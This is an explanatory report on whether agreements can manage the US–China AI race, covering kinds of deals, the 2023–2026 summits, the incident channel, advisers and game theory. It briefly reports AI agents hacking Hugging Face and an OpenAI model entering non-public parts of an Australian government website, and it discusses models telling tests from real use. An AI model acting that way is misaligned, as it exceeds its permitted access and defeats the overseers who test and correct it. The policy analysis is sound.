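# Can international agreement manage the US–China race in advanced AI, and what difference do leaders' scientific advisers make?

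## What would it mean to manage an AI race by agreement?

An AI race is a contest to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. The leading contestants in 2026 are companies in the United States and China, and both governments back them. Managing the race by agreement would mean that the governments accept some shared limit or procedure and keep to it while competing in other ways. States have made such agreements about battleships, nuclear weapons and germ weapons, and some held better than others. The possible terms of an AI agreement depend on who can build the technology, which danger the parties want to avoid, and what presidents believe about those dangers. Presidents form those beliefs mostly from what other people tell them.

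### What it takes to build advanced AI

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as summarising text, generating images and writing computer code. Developers train such a system, rather than program it line by line, by passing huge amounts of text, images or audio through a network of simple processing units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. The resulting strengths, called the model's weights, are stored in computer files, so a thief who copies the files has the model.

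Training a leading model takes data, skilled people and compute, which is the processing power that specialised chips supply. Bengio and colleagues, on evidence up to late 2025, put the cost of acquiring all this from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. Chips are the easiest of these ingredients for a government to control, because they have to be manufactured and shipped, while text can be copied and researchers can change employers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Export controls, the rules a state uses to restrict foreign access to such goods, are therefore important. Governments also watch talent. China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in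 the notes of *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

Compute is an imperfect handle, though. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models keep improving on a fixed amount of compute as data and algorithms get better. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will let people build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, on widely accessible hardware. (The phrase now has a second, looser use. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September that the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

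### Who is racing whom

The word "race" covers two contests, one between companies and one between states, and people disagree about how real the second is. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that the race that actually exists is among mostly American companies. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has loosened its chip controls several times. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most scholars reserve the term "arms race" for military uses of AI and don't apply it to AI competition as a whole.

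Still, both governments are involved in the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) accepts that American companies have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI, but notes that the US government awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military AI, with a ceiling of $200 million. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In China, the state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment in the AI industry.

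Governments would sign an AI agreement, and companies would have to obey it. According to a commentary in Arab News, talks on AI have to include more kinds of people than talks on missiles did, because many competing private firms drive American AI.

### Three dangers, and three kinds of deal

According to the same commentary, arms control dealt mainly with threats between states. AI creates those threats too, but people outside government could also misuse it, and AI systems could escape human control.

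The first risk is misuse. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, warns that small groups or individuals could gain biological capabilities that once belonged to advanced state laboratories. Cyberattacks are the more immediate case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point for reviving official US–China talks on AI risk. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such a tool, and each can do much to prevent this alone, by testing models before release and guarding the weights against theft. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) suggests an official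 subgroup on this problem.

A deal on misuse can therefore be loose, with each side doing what it would want to do anyway and telling the other what works. Agreement is harder on open models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. A rule against releasing models this way would protect Americans, but it would also restrict how Chinese firms spread their products, and Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to hold China back.

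Military escalation calls for a different kind of agreement, because the fear is that AI helps to start or widen a war that neither side intended. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Automation shortens the time for decisions in a crisis. AI capability is hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may consider striking first. An AI-enabled cyberattack could also be mistaken for a deliberate act of war, a possibility the Tsinghua text raises as well. The remedies are limits on military uses of AI and reliable ways to communicate when something goes wrong. Such a deal need not restrict AI laboratories. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions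 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that understanding does not address how capable the AI may become.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The worry starts in the laboratories, with how developers train models. They reward a system for behaviour they can measure, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system may do well in training and pursue something else afterwards. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that systems then lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as part of their evidence that AIs knowingly break rules. The incident falls short of a permanent loss of control, but it makes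 the earlier judgement less reassuring.

Racing makes this danger worse, they argue, because it takes time and money away from making systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The threat comes as much from a country's own laboratories as from its rival's, and the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. So a deal to prevent loss of control has to limit development itself, by restricting how large a system anyone may train or setting what a developer must show before going further, and each side would be giving up the thing it is competing for. The two sides could start with something less demanding, such as joint safety research, which Rendall and colleagues think might succeed even if other initiatives fail. They could also tell each other what worries them, as the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged before the September 2026 talks.

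Rendall and colleagues list three dangers, leaving out misuse and including being overtaken by a rival. The fear of being overtaken is real, but the two governments do not share it as they share the other fears, because each may hope for the outcome the other dreads. It mainly gives them a reason to keep racing.

### From a statement to a halt

The possible agreements form a rough scale, according to how much each side gives up.

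The least demanding kind of agreement is a statement of principle. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already held the policy for its own reasons. There is a nuclear precedent from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

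An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or misuse. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI version in September 2026. Such a channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack if the side that had the accident chooses to report it, but it does not restrain either side.

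The next step is to exchange testing methods. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Singer would withhold specialised biological knowledge and the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data, because a full exchange would spread the abilities the tests are meant to detect. American and Soviet scientists did something comparable in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating an explosion's size.

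With a ban on a specific use, the parties start to give up options. They might agree not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, while leaving all other military AI legal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them.

A cap on training limits the systems themselves. In the version that Finke examines, the parties limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model and raise the limit in steps as agreed conditions are met. The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships, though tonnage is a better guide to a battleship's power than compute is to a model's. AI would still advance under a cap through better data and algorithms.

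The most restrictive option is a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to stop AI capabilities from advancing toward superintelligence. In an earlier halt, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

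The need for verification, or checking that the other party is complying, grows along this scale. A government loses little if the other side does not honor a statement of principle, but it may lose the race if it observes a cap while the other side cheats. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that missiles and warheads have signatures that inspectors can detect, whereas algorithms are far harder to count, and it is harder still to tell what a given algorithm can do.

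### Promises and treaties, two parties or many

The pause in nuclear testing rested on parallel declarations, so even a very demanding restriction does not need a treaty. A political commitment is a leader's public promise. It needs no legislative approval, takes effect at once, and lapses when a leader stops honouring it. A treaty binds the state under international law, and in the United States it normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. It can also provide for inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes as its models of "hard law" the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectorate. But not every treaty includes such checks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and *Governing dual-use technologies*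 (2024) attributes cases of non-compliance to that gap.

States can also leave treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both let a party withdraw if it declared that extraordinary events required it, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, because the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time and the remaining parties would need time to respond. This matters for a cap or a halt, where the temptation to defect is strong, but not much for a promise that each side would keep anyway, like the one of 2024.

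How many states must join depends on the danger. Two may be enough to begin, and the draft agreement for a halt gives its executive council only two initial members, the United States and China. A rule on nuclear launch, however, concerns every nuclear power. The newsletter aisafetychina reports a proposal by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS to extend the 2024 understanding to Britain, France and Russia. Misuse concerns even more states, because a poorly guarded biological laboratory in any country could be exploited. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues for wide membership in general because the harms cross borders, as does the supply chain for the hardware that inspectors would want to trace. Each added party brings more demands, which is one reason to start with a deal between two states and add others later.

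### How advice reaches a leader

A scientific adviser is a scientist or technical expert whose judgement reaches a national leader, whether or not they hold an official post. The most straightforward route is an official post, such as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The holder has regular access to the leader, who can also dismiss them.

An expert council gives a collective judgement, which is usually slower and more cautious. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*. The report lists China among them, but not the United States or Russia. By design, it makes no specific policy recommendations, so someone closer to the leader has to turn its findings into a decision. Finke discusses a stronger role, in which a council would have to approve any loosening of a cap, but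 warns that governments might see this as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to sign.

Leaders learn what the rival is doing from intelligence briefings, which are secret, so outside scientists cannot correct them. The heads of AI companies know their unreleased systems better than anyone in government does. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on both countries to pace development, but neither president seemed interested, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Singer recommends that Washington use companies' advice, but cautions that they have commercial interests. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry.

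Scientists can also reach leaders through personal contacts. Albert Einstein held no government post in 1939, but a letter he signed warning of a possible atomic bomb reached Franklin Roosevelt through Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president.

Scientists can also influence several governments at once. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and remedies and carry them into government. Such a network can form in a Track 2 dialogue, in which non-officials from rival countries talk and pass on the results. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has run one on AI and national security with Tsinghua CISS since 2019, and an article in Tech Policy Press credits it with helping to prepare the official US–China meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting went poorly. The Americans sent technical experts, the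 Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that the talk drifted to politics and trade. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes giving scientists a leading role from the start.

Leaders have unusually little besides expert advice to go on when judging the risk of losing control of AI. A president can understand why it matters that a model found holes in banking software, but the evidence about control consists largely of test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so even a clean result needs interpreting. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may fix the wrong rules in place if it acts early, or wait too long if it holds out for proof. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete experience of superintelligence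 to dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who cannot assess the risk directly has to assess the advisers, by asking what they have seen, what they stand to gain, and whether people with different interests agree with them. The leader also needs expert judgement on whether the other side could break an agreement unnoticed, because even a president who accepts the danger has little reason to sign if advisers say it could.

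## What have the United States, China and Russia agreed so far?

Nearly everything the United States and China have agreed about AI since 2023 is little stronger than a statement of principle and far short of a halt. Russia has agreed to less than either country. Most recently, Trump and Xi announced an incident channel in September 2026, but neither government has published rules for using it.

### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023–2024

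The United States and China first endorsed the same text on AI risk in November 2023, at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration, but Russia did not. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that part of the danger came from the difficulty of controlling them. They resolved to identify shared risks, support research on them, and write national policies to address them, with each country free to choose its own. The declaration is not binding. Its one lasting result was the expert review that Britain commissioned at the summit, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

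The United States and China did not both sign anything more demanding at either of the next two summits in the series. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers promised to work out thresholds, meaning levels of risk at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. The United States signed, but China, which took part, did not. In Paris nine months later, China signed a general statement on inclusive AI and the United States refused. The UN General Assembly also adopted two resolutions in 2024, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, so Russia did not formally oppose them, but such resolutions are only recommendations.

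Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace direct talks between the US and Chinese governments to San Francisco, where Biden and Xi met two weeks after the Bletchley summit and agreed to start an official dialogue. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council, according to the Chinese account translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The two sides did not issue a joint statement or agree on any project.

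MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing sent diplomats because it treated AI somewhat as it had treated climate change, as a subject worth discussing partly because the discussion steadied the whole relationship. Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety and misuse. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips. These complaints probably did more damage than the mismatch, since better-matched delegations would still have had no authority to settle export controls.

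In August 2024 the United States and China agreed to arrange a second intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. It did not take place before Biden left office. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS wrote in September 2026 that the two governments had not officially discussed AI for more than two years.

The most specific promise of the Biden years came outside the dialogue. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs observes that the two countries had never before confirmed this formally at the level of leaders. The promise does not cover the systems that warn of incoming missiles or the software that ranks the options for replying, and AI in either place could shape a decision that a human formally makes. The promise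 also does not define control. Launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, so neither side could easily tell if the other broke the promise. Russia was not a party. A few months later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reviewed the bilateral talks and judged the results modest.

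### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's second administration was slow to resume talks with China on AI, and for its first year the two governments bargained mainly over chips. The announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 revived official interest, and Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not give a date or an agenda, or say which officials would take part.

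The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had both talked about it on television in different terms. Bessent described a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would be a deal only on misuse. Trump told Fox News that guardrails had come up and might happen, but in the same answer he doubted the idea because it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". A moment later he said he wanted some guardrails. It is difficult to infer a negotiating position from these remarks, and the White House may not yet have had one.

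The outcome of the summit as a whole was similarly loose. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that the United States came away with a list of deals and China with a doctrine, though both called the result stability. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity".

Each side also told its own public that the other needed the talks more. Trump and Bessent both stressed how far behind China was. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Such claims make it easier for a government to enter talks, but they also make it awkward for that government to make the first concession.

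### An alert system and two names for it

At talks in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before the presidents met in Washington, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were excluded, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen them. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang represented China, and Li described the talks as "not bad". The official Chinese account listed AI among the topics but did not address the proposal.

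All four of those officials handle finance or trade. On 24 September, the spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, diplomats and security officials ran the AI talks. The trade teams meet often and have a record of reaching deals, which is an advantage. But AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and soybeans, and nobody has announced a technical delegation like the one the Americans took to Geneva.

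Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and both governments published the outcome within a day. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is a list of eight points of consensus, reported in Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints the AI passages side by side, and they match almost word for word, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording.

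The American passage, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), creates a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese passage uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced an agreement on wording, but Chinese officials have kept using "AI", starting with the announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

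The difference between the two names is mostly branding for now. It could matter later if anyone took the phrase in its technical sense, because a channel reserved for accidents with superintelligence would not cover an ordinary AI agent that got out of control. An official on either side could use the difference as an excuse for not reporting an incident.

The texts also differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Apart from AI, the governments promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. Analysts found no major breakthrough in the summit but saw value in the working groups it set up.

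### What each president wants from global rules

Two days after the Chinese list appeared, a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China had changed its position on governing AI. The reporter said China had always argued for a broad, multilateral approach, with ethical guidelines and procedures to keep the technology under human control, while the United States preferred a narrow one, limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties. The new mechanism seemed closer to the American approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that China had always held that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that it was also willing to keep talking with Washington. He did not say whether a two-country mechanism could serve as a global framework.

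Other Chinese statements take the same position. In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries exchange views on risks and work together to prevent the malicious use of AI. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that on 23 October Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called on both countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to keep AI under human control. This is more ambitious than anything in the September texts, but it is hard to test because Wang did not describe a rule that would bind a Chinese laboratory.

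The American position changes more. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, and the United States has not softened that position since. Trump has been less consistent about limits agreed with China alone. In September 2026 he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese officials and state media were calling the same warnings fearmongering meant to help America, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Both governments then toned down their rhetoric. Even so, at the September summit Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*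 (2026).

By November Trump sounded warmer. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that they both thought guardrails for AI were good, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase nobody has publicly defined. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on the same day he told other foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails require very little, but they are hard to reconcile with a cap on training.

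### Who answers the incident channel?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents. The smaller group at Bletchley had taken up testing before release without China, so putting it on a shared agenda is a real change. But this was the American agenda, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

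The day after the Washington summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what kind of notice each side would owe. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported that neither government had yet defined a reportable incident, described what the side receiving an alert should do, or named the people or agency that would staff the channel.

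A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. US officials could reasonably decide either way about whether they had to tell Beijing. An American company's system had entered a government network without permission, which is close to the main kind of incident the channel is meant for. But the network was not Chinese, the damage was small, and reporting it would have revealed something about an unreleased model to a rival. With no agreed threshold, the officials would be deciding alone, probably in a hurry.

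Commentators like to compare it with the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, which came with more detail. An annex to the 1963 agreement specified the telegraph circuit, its route and the equipment at each end. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for what to report and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

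A line also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. The presidents' backing for the AI channel may help. Still, the people who answer will need the standing to reach a leader quickly and enough technical knowledge to understand what they hear, and few offices in either capital have both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that responsibility for AI is spread across many bodies, and that the wider dialogue will require institutions on both sides that can define risk thresholds, evaluate models and speak with authority. It expects the process to take at least one to two years. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also quoted by EconoTimes, would start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

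### Shenzhen, in two versions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier.

Bessent described the best-known result on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let the technology be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he gave a third wording, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne, which carried Reuters' report of the interview, cites no written text.

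These three formulations would permit different things. If a commander approves an operation and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets for six hours, the last version allows it, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version, taken literally, would require a person to take part in each choice. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, since a person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may have little control. Neither government would have to change much under the looser readings. The Pentagon, for example, adopted a directive in 2012 that called for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

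The Chinese account is more general and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view of what the countries should do, whereas it reports that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for the relationship.

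Bessent did not necessarily invent the agreement. Chinese summaries of such meetings are selective and tend to favour broad wording, and a military rule is compatible with Xi's sentence. The two leaders may well have informally agreed to the idea in conversation. But the US side has described the understanding orally, in three versions, and China has not confirmed it, so a negotiator could hardly hold either side to it. The September text on the incident channel is firmer because both governments published the same words.

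It is also unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, they had announced no separate date for it. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the exchange would be the presidents' own meeting, and Bessent's speech suggested the same, since he expected the Shenzhen meeting to "advance" the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor AsiaOne's mentions a session of officials or experts. The governments kept their promise if a conversation between the two presidents counts, but if the dialogue was supposed to let specialists compare how they test models, there is no public sign that it has met since Manhattan.

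### The three presidents' declaration

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day for a meeting of the three largest nuclear powers. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint statement, which has four short points. The presidents committed themselves to reforming the United Nations. They plan to increase supplies of refined petroleum products. They hold that the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought, and said the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

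The declaration does not mention AI or limit weapons, and the presidents announced no arms control talks. Trump has wanted a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals since his first term. China has always refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The promised dialogue has no timetable. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

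The sentence about nuclear war has a discouraging history. The five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, China and Russia, issued it together in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, called the repetition positive and asked for action on disarmament as well.

The dialogue on nuclear risks could still matter for AI. It is the only standing promise of talks that include all three countries, and the ordinary meaning of "nuclear risk" covers the use of AI in nuclear warning and command. Sun Chenghao had proposed extending the Lima statement to Russia, which the three presidents could easily have done in a single sentence at Shenzhen. They didn't, and no public account of the meeting explains why. Wang Yi said afterwards that the three countries would keep coordinating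 at working level, so officials could still add AI to the dialogue without another summit.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Two days later, on 21 November, Russia did take part in a narrower decision about AI. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draw up a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

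The United States had proposed a slower course, five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules. China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the same forum that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover only those that nobody could switch off once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a country could support the ban while still building almost any armed drone. The forum works by consensus, so the decision shows that none of the three countries blocked it, but probably nothing more about their positions.

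The decision is relevant to what Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen. If the two presidents agreed that people must take part in military decisions, they could use the Geneva talks to write the rule down and get other states to accept it. But Bessent emphasized "major" actions, which may exclude most of what the UN experts will debate, because a single drone picking a single target is not a major action.

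### Before Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. Trade seems likely to take up most of the meeting. AsiaOne reported that the presidents still have to settle their tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce, and Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". The G20 itself may do little on AI or other issues. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Washington had already removed much of the substance from the agenda by July and was treating the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders. The action plan they promised in Shenzhen could naturally include an item on AI, but neither government has announced one.

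Nothing that the United States and China have both accepted, from Bletchley to Shenzhen, limits the development of AI. They have not restricted the compute that a laboratory may use, the capabilities it may build or the models it may release. They have set no threshold at which a model would require extra safeguards or an accident would require a telephone call to the other side. There are no inspections or exchanges of data on training, and neither side is obliged to answer the other's questions.

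Some of this is deliberate. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiation or discussion of export controls and open-model policy, because they think arms-control-style bargaining would make the dialogue fail. That may be good advice for dealing with misuse, but it does much less to address loss of control. A laboratory in either country could start training a far more capable model tomorrow without telling anyone abroad, and its government would still be complying with every text described here.

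## Why would rivals who fear the same disaster keep racing?

Trump and Xi both say that people must stay in control of AI, yet neither has accepted a limit on building it. They may not mean it, but even two governments that sincerely want to slow down can each have a good reason not to. Political scientists were studying how that happens long before AI became a concern.

Scholars call the basic problem the security dilemma: steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. No world government exists to enforce promises, so each state guards against what the others might do, and the others see its precautions as threats. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, noted that this can leave every state worse off even when all would be content to keep things as they are. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation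 in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out an AI race. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI and protect the American lead. The moderator then told the players that this had raised the odds of China invading Taiwan, which makes chips.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It offers two descriptions of the race, each with a different remedy.

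In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other does better by betraying him, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. If the AI race is like this, each government will race whether or not it expects its rival to. An agreement will then last only if each government expects the punishment for cheating to outweigh the gain.

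In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, a group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay in place, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Nobody wants to leave if the others will stay, because a share of the stag is better than a hare. But a hunter who suspects that someone else is about to leave should go after a hare first. If the AI race is like this, neither government wants to cheat while the other keeps its word, so the agreement mainly has to give each side good enough evidence that the other is complying.

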